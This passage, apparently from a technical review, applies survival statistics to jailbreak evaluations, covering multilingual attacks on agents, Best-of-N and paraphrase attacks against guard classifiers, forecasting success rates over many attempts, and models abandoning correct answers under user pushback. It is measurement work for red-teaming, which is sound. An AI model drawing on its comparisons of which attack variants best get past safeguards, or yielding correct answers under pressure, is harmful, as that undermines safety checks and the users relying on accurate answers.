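Earlier studies of chatbots found that harmful requests work better in languages with little training data. Talokar and colleagues tested this on agents by running the attacks on three of the models in seven languages. They used a Cox model stratified by request, which gives each request its own baseline hazard in English. Each other language multiplies that hazard by a ratio that is the same for all requests and strategies. They therefore compared Telugu, for example, with English only within the same request, so large differences in difficulty between requests don't distort the comparison. The attacker followed the same English plan in every language, which also makes the comparison fair across strategies.

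The table gives the 95% intervals for the hazard ratios. A ratio below 1 means the agent was harder to jailbreak than it was in English.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
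| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, some lying above it and some below. If language made no difference, about one would exclude 1 by chance. After correction for the 18 comparisons, only Telugu on Qwen3-Next and, narrowly, Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash remain significant. Even these intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the 176 instances are 44 tasks with four wordings each. The data still support the paper's general conclusion that less common languages do not consistently make agents easier to jailbreak.

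The Telugu result shows that a hazard ratio can capture a difference in speed that ASR@10 misses. Its interval is centred on about 0.57, which suggests a large difference, but after ten strategies the attacker had succeeded on 80% of instances in Telugu and 85% in English. These figures are compatible because ASR@10 doesn't measure how quickly the attacker succeeds on requests that are easy enough to jailbreak within ten strategies in both languages. For example, if each strategy has a 50% chance of jailbreaking a request in English and a 33% chance in Telugu, the attacker needs two strategies on average in English and three in Telugu, but is almost certain to succeed within ten in both (99.9% and 98%).

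A jailbreak can take longer because the agent performs the task poorly, rather than because it is better at refusing. Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that in Hindi and Telugu the agent often attempted the task but used its tools imperfectly, so the output did not achieve the attacker's goal. They also scored each run on whether the agent used the right tools in the right way. On that score, Qwen3-Next was slightly more harmful in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6).

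The paper also reports results for an attacker who can switch languages. GPT-5.1 was jailbroken on 44% of instances in English and on 77% in at least one of the seven languages. Part of that increase comes from the extra attempts, since seven languages allow up to 70 strategies per instance. A fair comparison would give the attacker 70 strategies in English.

### Ties, and a model for whole-number times

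The Cox model assumes that time is continuous, so no two events happen at exactly the same time. Here time is measured in strategies, a whole number from one to ten, so ties are frequent. On Qwen3-Next, about six of the seven language runs for each request ended in a jailbreak. Even if each of those six were equally likely to occur at any of the ten strategies, at least two would occur at the same one 85% of the time.

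For example, suppose an attacker pursues the same 100 requests in English and in Telugu. The jailbreak succeeds at an earlier strategy in English on 30 requests and in Telugu on 18. On 40 requests it succeeds at the same strategy in both languages, and on 12 it succeeds in neither. Only the pairs with a clear order provide information about the hazard ratio, so the estimate for Telugu relative to English is 18/30 = 0.6. But the Breslow and Efron approximations, which statistical software commonly uses for ties, in effect count each tied pair as one earlier success for each language, which raises the estimate to (18 + 40)/(30 + 40) = 0.83.

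Talokar and colleagues do not say how they handled ties. If they used one of these approximations, the true hazard ratios are probably further from 1 than the published ones. That would strengthen the Telugu result, but it could also mean that the study missed smaller differences between languages.

A discrete-time model avoids the problem. The analyst makes one row of data for every strategy that the attacker tried, with the request, the language, the strategy number and whether the strategy succeeded. A request that falls at the third strategy has three rows, with outcomes 0, 0 and 1, and one that never falls has ten rows of 0. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows then estimates

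log[h/(1 − h)] = effect of strategy number + effect of request + effect of language.

Ties cause no difficulty because each row is a separate trial with its own probability. Each request has only a few rows per language, so analysts usually treat the request effects as draws from a common distribution instead of estimating each one separately.

The logistic model gives an odds ratio. To keep a hazard ratio, the analyst can replace the left-hand side with log[−log(1 − h)], which amounts to assuming that

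1 − h(Telugu) = [1 − h(English)]^(hazard ratio).

The choice matters when single attempts often succeed. In their conference slides, Talokar and colleagues call the effect of language a "risk multiplier". With a hazard of 50% in English and a ratio of 0.57, direct multiplication gives 29% for Telugu, the last formula gives 33% and the logistic model gives 36%. With a hazard of 2% in English and the same ratio, all three methods give about 1.1%. Direct multiplication can also produce impossible values, such as 120% for a hazard of 60% and a ratio of 2.

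### Wrong answers under pressure

Li and colleagues studied nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with one of 700 questions from 39 academic subjects, and they kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The user then objected up to eight times, using templates such as "Are you sure?", an appeal to expert knowledge or a wrong answer presented as the right one. The event is the first wrong answer, and a conversation that stays correct for eight rounds is right-censored. The data cover 36,951 rounds.

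The numbers do not apply to jailbreaks, because nobody asked the model for anything harmful when it gave up a correct answer. The methods are still relevant, because many real attacks also take place within one conversation, where each message builds on the last, and Li and colleagues tested whether the Cox model's main assumption holds in that setting.

Their predictors include semantic drift, which measures how much the user's messages change in meaning. They convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Abrupt drift is the distance between the current message's list and the previous message's list, and cumulative drift is the sum of these distances since the conversation began.

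The standard check of the Cox model's assumption that hazard ratios are constant compares, at each failure, a predictor's value in the conversation that failed with its average among those still at risk. If the predictor's effect is constant, these differences show no trend over time. The differences for abrupt drift did show a trend (p = 0.03 in the simpler model and 0.02 in a larger one), and the evidence against a constant effect was stronger for the interactions between drift and model identity (p = 0.003). Cumulative drift passed the check. A single hazard ratio for abrupt drift is therefore an average over rounds in which its effect differs. The p-values don't measure how much the effect differs, since a dataset of this size can reveal small departures.

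Li and colleagues recommend accelerated failure time models instead. These describe how a predictor stretches or shrinks the waiting time, not how it multiplies the hazard. The model is

log T = μ + σε,

where μ depends on the predictors, ε is random and σ sets how widely the times vary. If a predictor lowers μ enough to halve the median wait, it halves every other percentile as well. The factor of one half is called the acceleration factor, although a factor below 1 means an earlier failure.

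The accelerated failure time models and the Cox models were almost equally good at ranking conversations by risk. Given two conversations, the accelerated failure time models identified which would fail first about 87% of the time, and the Cox models 86% to 87% of the time. The accelerated failure time models were better at predicting the probability of survival. Li and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Averaged over the eight rounds, the score was about 0.18 for the accelerated failure time models and 0.34 for the Cox models.

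Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the failure of proportional hazards, but this can't be the whole explanation. Their best-scoring model uses the Weibull distribution, whose hazard is

h(t) = k × t^(k−1) × e^(−kμ), with k = 1/σ.

The predictors affect only the last factor, so the ratio between the hazards of two conversations is the same at every t. The Weibull model therefore makes the same proportional hazards assumption as the Cox model, and also assumes a particular shape for the baseline hazard.

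The Brier scores also look odd. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every conversation in every round gives a score of 0.25, so the Cox models did worse than a forecast that uses no data. Yet they ranked conversations well, which suggests a fault in how the analysis turned hazards into survival probabilities. In the eighth round, one accelerated failure time model has a Brier score of 0.000, which would mean nearly perfect prediction. But of the 140 test conversations whose outcomes the paper reports, 52 survived all eight rounds and 88 did not, and the same model makes mistakes when it ranks them. More likely, the scoring counted the censored conversations as failures in the last round.

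The two kinds of model have similar scores in the first two rounds (0.123 for both in the first, and 0.223 against 0.207 in the second for the simplest versions). The study is good evidence that the effect of abrupt drift changes during a conversation, but weak evidence that accelerated failure time models fit such data better.

### Abrupt and cumulative drift

The two kinds of drift have opposite effects. For GPT-4o, abrupt drift had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 and an acceleration factor of about 0.15. Cumulative drift lowered the hazard, and its acceleration factors ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 across the nine models. Li and colleagues conclude that sudden changes of subject or tone disrupt a model, but that a model that survives several changes adapts to them.

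The link between abrupt drift and failure may partly reflect the content of the messages. The objections came from eight fixed templates, two of which name a specific wrong answer. If those two are more persuasive and also further in meaning from the other six, abrupt drift will predict failure even if it doesn't cause it. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomizing the order of the templates and comparing the failure rate for the same template after a similar message and after a very different one.

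The protective effect of cumulative drift is less certain, because the accelerated failure time models use one summary of drift per conversation. Suppose every message differs from the last by 0.4. A conversation that fails in round 2 has a cumulative drift of 0.4, and one that lasts all eight rounds has 2.8. If the summary stops when the conversation fails, high cumulative drift will be associated with long survival because longer conversations have more messages. If the summary always covers all eight rounds, it includes messages that the user sent after the failure. The Cox models avoid this problem by updating drift every round, and they also show a protective effect, so it may be real.

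Another result in the same paper seems to conflict with the protective effect of cumulative drift. Li and colleagues describe their high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. Median survival in this group was 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. Both findings can be true if conversations with more cumulative drift also had larger abrupt jumps, because only the regression models adjust for those jumps. In that case, the protective effect appears only after adjustment, and a provider could not treat a conversation with high cumulative drift as safe.

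Li and colleagues also turned one of their models into a warning system. At each round t, it calculates the probability that a conversation that is still correct will fail within the next two rounds:

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t).

If S(3) is 0.8 and S(5) is 0.6, a conversation that survives round 3 has a 25% risk of failing by round 5. The system raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold. It raised one before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, usually two rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that did not. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of failures and raised false alarms in 32% of the conversations that did not fail.

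A provider could use the same calculation to flag accounts or conversations that seem close to a jailbreak. The calculation would have to use only the messages received so far. The published test ran on finished conversations, so it does not establish how well the system performs on unfinished ones.

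## Does the model weaken under repeated attempts, or do the easy requests fall first?

Requests that resist the first few attempts tend to resist the next few as well. In Topol's test of Phi-3 Mini, 26 of the 60 prompts produced a jailbreak within five attempts, but only 5 of the remaining 34 produced one in the next five. The average hazard for each half of the test is the constant hazard that would leave the same share of prompts standing:

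attempts 1 to 5: 1 − (34/60)^(1/5) = 10.7%

attempts 6 to 10: 1 − (29/34)^(1/5) = 3.1%

If the true hazard were constant, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

The hazard fell because the set of prompts still under test changed. The model's resistance did not change, since every attempt sent the same prompt to the same model in a new conversation. The tenth attempt at a prompt therefore had the same chance of success as the first. Topol describes attempts one to six as a critical window in which the model's guardrails weaken, but weakening guardrails would have made the hazard rise.

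Part of this change is a shift in the mix of categories. Misinformation prompts made up 20 of the 60 at the start but only 5 of the 34 that survived five attempts, because the other 15 had already produced a jailbreak. If the 34 survivors had kept producing jailbreaks at the overall early rate, about 15 more would have done so by attempt 10. If each category had kept its own early rate, the number would have been between 11 and 12. The actual number was 5, so the shift between categories accounts for about a third of the shortfall. Differences between prompts in the same category, and some luck, can account for the rest.

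### A mixture of easy and hard requests

Suppose a test set has 50 easy requests, each with a 40% chance of being jailbroken on each attempt, and 50 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. These probabilities never change. The table shows the expected numbers.

| Attempt | Easy requests at risk | Hard requests at risk | First jailbreaks | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 21 | 21% |
| 2 | 30 | 49 | 13 | 16% |
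| 3 | 18 | 48 | 8.2 | 12% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 46 | 3.5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 42 | 1.0 | 2.5% |

The hazard starts at 21%, the average of 40% and 2%, and approaches 2% as the easy requests drop out.

In general, a request with a constant success probability p survives k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The survival function for the whole test set is the average of this over all requests:

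S(k) = average of (1 − p)^k.

The hazard at attempt k is the average p among the requests that are still at risk:

h(k) = average of [p × (1 − p)^(k−1)] ÷ average of (1 − p)^(k−1).

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) weights each request in the average. As k grows, it shrinks fastest for the easiest requests, so the average shifts towards the hard ones, and the hazard falls whenever the requests differ in difficulty. Medical statisticians call such differences frailty. The frailest patients in a group tend to die first, so the death rate among the rest can fall even if nobody's health improves.

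Differences between requests can only make the hazard fall. A rising hazard is therefore evidence that something changed during the test, such as the attacker learning from earlier replies. A falling hazard is ambiguous, because it could also come from an attacker who uses the best ideas first.

A tester can separate the two explanations by continuing to attempt each request after its first success. If each request's probability of a jailbreak, p, stays constant, about the same share of responses will be jailbreaks at attempt 100 as at attempt 1, even though the hazard of a first jailbreak has fallen. This takes more attempts than stopping early, but it gives an estimate of p for each request.

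Zhang and colleagues collected their 100 responses per request in this way. For one defence they tested on Llama 3.1 8B, the average hazard was 4.7% at the first attempt, 3.1% over attempts 2 to 10 and 0.9% over attempts 11 to 100. These figures come from success rates averaged over every possible order of the 100 responses, so a change in the model over time can't explain the decline.

### When success probabilities follow a Beta distribution

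Real test sets contain more than two levels of difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1),

and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which means that many requests are very hard.

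A failed attempt multiplies the density by 1 − p, because that is the probability of failing. After k − 1 failures, the success probabilities of the surviving requests therefore follow a Beta distribution with b + k − 1 in place of b. The hazard at attempt k is the mean of this new distribution:

h(k) = a / (a + b + k − 1).

Multiplying the values of 1 − h gives the survival function,

S(k) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

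Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success probability of 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The table compares this mixture with a test set in which every request has exactly that probability.

| Failed attempts so far | Hazard at the next attempt, mixture | Requests surviving, mixture | Requests surviving if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
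| 10 | 2.8% | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 11% | practically none |

Both test sets have an ASR@1 of 9.1%. After 100 attempts, about a quarter of the requests in the mixture have still not been jailbroken, but the formula that assumes all requests are equally difficult to jailbreak predicts fewer than one in 10,000. The same error, on a smaller scale, produced the prediction of 27 successful scenarios in Anthropic's coding test, when there were 13.

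For large k, the survival function is close to

S(k) ≈ C × k^(−a),

where the constant C depends on a and b. This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−a), which is about 0.4 when a is 0.4. For equal requests, by contrast, every additional attempt removes the same share of the survivors, so the decline is exponential and far faster.

Differences in how p varies across requests can also explain why one attack overtakes another as the number of attempts grows. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds machine-written text to the request did better on the first attempt than one that randomly alters letters and capitalization. The random changes caught up by attempt 15, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the added text. The added text apparently works well on many requests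 and almost never on the rest, so repeating it helps little once it has succeeded on the first group.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack with random changes, Best-of-N, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. The average hazard per attempt was therefore about 0.5% over the first 100 attempts and about 0.01% over the remaining 9,900.

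Few testers can afford 10,000 attempts per request, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from fewer. They found that their curves roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) = c × N^(−d),

with constants c and d that they fitted for each model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the share of surviving requests, so this is close to the power law above. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates, after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

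A power law was surprising because the chance that k independent attempts at a single request all fail decreases exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points this out and confirms it for each request in the Best-of-N data, finding the power law only in the average across requests.

The reason is the share of requests that are very hard. After k attempts, most requests with p well above 1/k have been jailbroken, while most with p well below 1/k have not. S(k) is therefore roughly proportional to the share of requests with p below 1/k, and if p follows a Beta distribution, that share shrinks like (1/k)^a. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, survival follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). The rest of the distribution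 affects only the early part of the curve.

Their result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law allows. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so the test set contained no requests hard enough to slow the rise.

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes and find the values of a and b that make the counts most probable. A request with no success in n attempts contributes the probability S(n) to this calculation, exactly as a censored observation does in survival analysis. The method also works if some requests got more attempts than others. The forecast for a larger budget N starts from the measured survival at n and extends it with the power law:

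S(N) = S(n) × (n/N)^a.

If 30% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast is that 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% will survive 1,000 attempts, which gives an ASR@1000 of 88%.

A test of SABER used the same 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request missed the measured value by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which estimates p for each request as the share of its 100 attempts that succeeded and inserts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N, missed by 12.04 points. If none of a request's 100 attempts succeeded, the simpler method sets p to zero and predicts that further attempts will never succeed. This is the same mistake as counting an aborted run as safe, and the method's forecasts were too low for 11 of the 12 combinations.

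Some errors were larger than the average. For the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, SABER predicted 82.5% and the simple method predicted 67.0%, while the measured rate was 88.6%. From only ten attempts per request, SABER predicted an ASR@50 of 93.1% for an attack that reached 93.3%, while the simple method predicted 70.6%.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a chosen success rate. In three examples with 200 measured attempts per request, the predicted numbers of attempts for a 95% success rate were 466, 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Under the formula, a smaller a means more attempts are needed, although Feng and colleagues write that a small a keeps the number modest. For example, if 20% of requests survive 100 attempts, reducing this to 5% takes 100 × 4^(1/a) attempts in total,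 which is 3,200 if a is 0.4 and about 570 if a is 0.8.

### Does the power law hold at larger budgets?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that it does not, and that survival eventually falls faster than any fixed power of the number of attempts. In this model, borrowed from the physics of glass, each request has a barrier E and a success probability of

p = e^(−E).

The barriers follow a normal distribution, whose tail thins out quickly, so there are far fewer extremely hard requests than under a Beta distribution.

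For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, the estimated barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so the typical request has a success probability of about 1.2%. The table shows the survival these values imply, next to a power law with the same level and slope at 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Surviving, normally distributed barriers | Surviving, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
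| 1,000 | 7% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 4% |

A tester who saw only the first 100 attempts could easily accept either curve.

Biroli ran 10,000 attempts on each of up to 400 requests and measured the exponent at different points on the curve. It rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, without levelling off. On both Qwen models tested, the new model used at most 100 altered versions of each request to predict the surviving share after 10,000, and it was more accurate than the Beta model. Its typical error was a factor of 1.2, compared with the Beta model's 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger. The new model was also more accurate with a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

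The same pattern may appear in the earlier studies. SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two. Hughes and colleagues report that their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. A power law fitted to early attempts would give forecasts that are too low if the true curve steepens later.

The two forecasts differ less in practice than the factors suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only once both predicted success rates were above 99.9%. The new model was also fitted to 300 responses for each altered version of a request, much more data than SABER's 100 attempts per request. Most of the tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker cannot do, although a smaller test with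 altered characters gave similar results. SABER's record is good enough to rely on for forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000, but for forecasts to 10,000 the power law probably makes a model look safer than it is.

How resistant requests are handled also affects the estimates. Biroli enters requests that never produced a jailbreak as censored observations. A simpler analysis would estimate a barrier for each request and average the results, leaving out requests with fewer than three jailbreaks because they provide too little data. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowers the average barrier from 2.75 to 2.05 and roughly doubles the apparent typical success probability, from 6% to 13%.

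### Does survival become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, or with a weak one, their survival curves followed a power law. When they added text optimized to break the model's refusals, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B gained an exponential factor:

S(k) ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

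The same kind of attack on a stronger GPT model left the power law intact.

The exponential factor appears when no request is close to perfectly safe. If every request has a success probability of at least p_min, then

S(k) ≤ (1 − p_min)^k.

With a p_min of 1%, no more than 0.004% of requests can survive 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues conclude that a strong attack on a weak model leaves even the safest requests with some irreducible chance of a harmful answer.

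Biroli points out that any finite test set has a hardest request. After enough attempts to jailbreak all the others, the curve shows only that request's survival probability, which always declines exponentially. With 400 requests, S(k) below 0.25% corresponds to less than one surviving request. In the Qwen data, the exponential decline appeared earlier in smaller random subsets of the requests, as we would expect if the size of the test set causes it.

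The two explanations are mathematically the same but have different implications. If p_min is a property of the model, adding more requests to the test will not change it, and attackers can expect to succeed on every request within a predictable number of attempts. If it is a property of the test set, a larger set will include harder requests and the exponential decline will start later. Biroli's subsets are good evidence for the second explanation of the Qwen data, but those tests used random noise, while Halder and colleagues saw the change under optimized attacks. An optimized attack could raise the success probability of every request, including the hardest, which would make the exponential decline start earlier whether or not there is a true minimum. Repeating the subset analysis on the Llama 3.2 data would help settle the question.

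For now, a tester should not conclude much from the part of a curve where only a few requests remain. Llama 3 8B, the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues explained, is probably another case where the test set ran out of hard requests.

### Requests that may be impossible

All these models assume that every request will eventually succeed. The Beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so a forecast based on it always approaches 100% as attempts increase, whatever the data. But some requests may never succeed with a given attack, for example because a filter blocks every version of them.

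Cure models allow for this. Medical statisticians developed them for diseases in which some patients are cured and will never relapse, and Yin and colleagues describe the reverse case, patients who never recover. If a share π of the requests is impossible and the others have a survival function S₀(k), then

S(k) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(k).

The curve levels off at π instead of falling to zero. Feng and colleagues describe this extension of their model in an appendix, using a Beta distribution for the requests that can be jailbroken.

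Estimating π is difficult because Phi-3's results fit two very different descriptions. In one, 46% of the prompts can never produce a jailbreak, and the rest each have a 28% chance per attempt. In the other, every prompt can produce a jailbreak, and the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.25 and b = 0.88.

| Attempts | Surviving if 46% are impossible | Surviving under the Beta distribution |
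|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 | 46% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 15% |

The cure model and the Beta model both match the survival that Topol measured after five and ten attempts, but for another 90 attempts per prompt, the cure model predicts one more jailbreak and the Beta model predicts about 13. They also differ slightly at the first attempt, where the cure model predicts 9 jailbreaks and the Beta model 13. With 60 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

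A larger budget helps but cannot fully settle the question, because a run of failures, like the 1,000 failed variants in FAR.AI's test, only puts an upper limit on the success probability. That limit is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 10,000, but never zero. This matters if the attacker can make many more attempts than the tester. If a request's success probability is 0.03%, all 1,000 attempts in a test would probably fail, but an attacker who made 10,000 would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

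Zhang and colleagues tried to predict what would happen beyond their 100 attempts on three target models protected by the same defence. They used a cure model, with a Beta distribution for the success rates of the requests that can be jailbroken. The fitted cure model could not reproduce the results from those 100 attempts.

| Target model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Predicted ASR@1000 |
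|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The predictions for 1,000 attempts are lower than the success rates already measured at 100, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the error to the Beta distribution, which they think cannot describe a mix of requests that succeed on nearly every attempt and requests that rarely succeed.

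Another possible cause is that the fit classified every request that failed in all 100 attempts as impossible, which would explain why all three predictions are slightly below the measured ASR@100. The Beta distribution for the remaining requests would then predict that some of these also fail 100 times, making the total predicted number of failures too high. Treating the requests that failed as censored would avoid this, because the fit could then count some of them as impossible and others as merely hard.

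A curve that levels off does not prove that some requests are impossible either. In the Best-of-N tests, the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 stopped rising at large budgets. Hughes and colleagues traced this to the automatic judge, which had wrongly marked some responses as jailbreaks. The attack stopped at those responses and was not resumed after people reclassified them as failures. These requests were counted as surviving the whole budget, although their runs had ended early. Censoring each of these runs at its last attempt would not have produced the same plateau.

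Evidence that some requests are impossible to jailbreak has to come partly from outside the survival curve. If a developer can show that a fixed filter rejects every version of a request that the attack can generate, that supports an estimate of π in a way that more attempts alone cannot. Without such evidence, a tester can report the share of requests that survived and the number of attempts each one faced, and leave open how many of them could ever be jailbroken.

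## Where does the assumption of independent attempts fail?

Forecasts for 1,000 or 10,000 attempts usually treat the attempts at a request as independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chance that the next succeeds. Real attempts often aren't independent, because an attacker may send the same prompt twice or rewrite it after each refusal. Outcomes on different requests can also be linked, because a trick that works on one request often works on others.

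Dependence between attempts affects some calculations more than others. The Kaplan–Meier curve is valid however attempts at the same request are related. If results for different requests are related, the curve is still right on average over many repeated tests, but its margin of error is too small.

| Calculation | Needs independent attempts at a request? | Needs independent requests? |
|---|---|---|
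| Kaplan–Meier curve | No | No |
| Margin of error around the curve | No | Yes |
| Log-rank test or Cox p-value | No | Yes |
| 1 − (1 − p)^k for one request | Yes, with the same p each time | Does not apply |
| Forecast from a Beta distribution | Yes, with the same p each time | Yes, for its margin of error |

### One attempt counted a hundred times

Zhang and colleagues found that some attempts in their own data were not independent. One of their attacks uses a fixed template to rewrite each request as a code-completion task, so it produced only one prompt per request, and the target model ran at temperature zero. They collected 100 responses for each request and described them as "one attempt replicated", because the responses differed only through small numerical effects in how the server batched its work.

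Zhang and colleagues discovered this when they counted how many different prompts the attack had sent. Nobody could have noticed it by reading the responses, since each was a genuine answer from the model. The researchers then raised the temperature to 1 for every attack and repeated the whole test.

When every attempt is an exact duplicate of the first, the survival curve is misleading because a request either succeeds at the first attempt or never does. If 30% succeed at the first attempt, the curve drops to 70% and stays there. A cure model would fit this curve perfectly by classifying the other 70% of requests as impossible, although the tester has in effect tried each of them only once. The formula for independent attempts makes the opposite error and predicts that practically every request will succeed within 100 attempts.

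Zhang and colleagues recommend a check that needs only the stored responses. For each request, the tester divides the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, then takes the median over all requests. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main results. A low value is a warning but doesn't prove that the attempts were dependent, because a filter that blocks every prompt with the same standard refusal also produces identical responses. A high value doesn't prove independence either, since two refusals that differ by one word count as distinct.

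Some attacks produce duplicates only some of the time. For example, ten attempts with JailBroken use about six of its eight templates on average. At temperature zero, the other four or so attempts, which repeat a template, would add almost nothing.

Attempts can also share one source of randomness but not another. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier LlamaGuard-3 to screen each prompt before it reached Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the fixed code prompt with an attack that scrambles letters and capitalization differently on each attempt.

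| | Fixed prompt | 100 scrambled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the classifier | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Requests with at least one pass, out of 100 | 14 | 53 |
| Requests jailbroken, out of 100 | 13 | 16 |

With the fixed prompt, 10 requests passed on all 100 attempts, 86 passed on none, and only 4 passed on some but not all. The classifier in effect made one decision per request, although the model behind it wrote a new answer each time a prompt got through. The scrambled prompts had a lower success rate per attempt but succeeded at least once on almost four times as many requests.

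However, different wording doesn't guarantee a new decision, so whether a new prompt counts as a new attempt depends on what the classifier reacts to. A third attack, which paraphrased each request, also sent about 100 different prompts per request. It got past LlamaGuard-3 on 86 requests, compared with 53 for scrambling. Against another classifier, WildGuard, it succeeded on 67 requests, compared with 93 for scrambling.

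The defence can add its own randomness. SAGE tells the model to assess a request and then answer it in the same response, so each attempt gets a new safety decision as well as a new answer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the number of requests jailbroken within 100 attempts fell from 59 to 16 with SAGE and from 96 to 83 with no defence. With SelfDefend, which uses a separate model whose temperature is always 0, the number fell from 21 to 13.

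### Several responses to each altered prompt

Biroli studied attacks with two budgets, in which the attacker makes N altered versions of a request and collects M responses to each. The total is N × M attempts, but responses to the same version share whatever makes that version strong or weak. If p is the success probability of one version, all M of its responses fail with probability (1 − p)^M. The chance of at least one success is therefore

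ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of {1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N}.

Suppose half of the altered versions of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. A single attempt then has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker can make ten attempts.

| Altered versions | Responses to each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 56% |
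| 5 | 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |

Only the last row matches the formula for independent attempts, 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%. In the first row, the attacker has a 50% chance of choosing a version that fails however many responses they sample.

The order of the attempts also affects the shape of the hazard. If the attacker collects ten responses to one version before moving to the next, the hazard starts at 10% and falls to 2.4% by the tenth attempt, because nine failures suggest that the version is useless. It returns to 10% at the eleventh attempt, when the attacker switches to a new version. The Kaplan–Meier curve is correct for this schedule, but it doesn't describe an attacker who uses a new version every time.

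In Biroli's model, extra responses to the same version help less once M, the number of responses per version, approaches one divided by the success probability of the best versions. For a typical request, the best versions succeed about 12% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 63% on Llama 3.1 8B, so returns start to diminish at around eight responses per version on Qwen and two on Llama. Reporting only the product N × M hides this difference.

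The simplest remedy is to report N and M separately and treat each altered version, with all its responses, as one attempt. Talokar and colleagues did something similar by counting a whole strategy of up to ten turns as one attempt. The turns in a conversation depend heavily on one another, but this way of counting let them estimate a survival curve without making assumptions about that dependence.

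### Attackers who learn

If an attacker learns from each refusal, its chance of success rises with each attempt, and a forecast based on the first attempt will be too low. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack, the tree search TAP, used up to three refinement steps. Against Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step, and against Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. (These totals differ from the 393 and 685 confirmed jailbreaks that Franco lists elsewhere.) Franco concludes that further steps help the attacker little.

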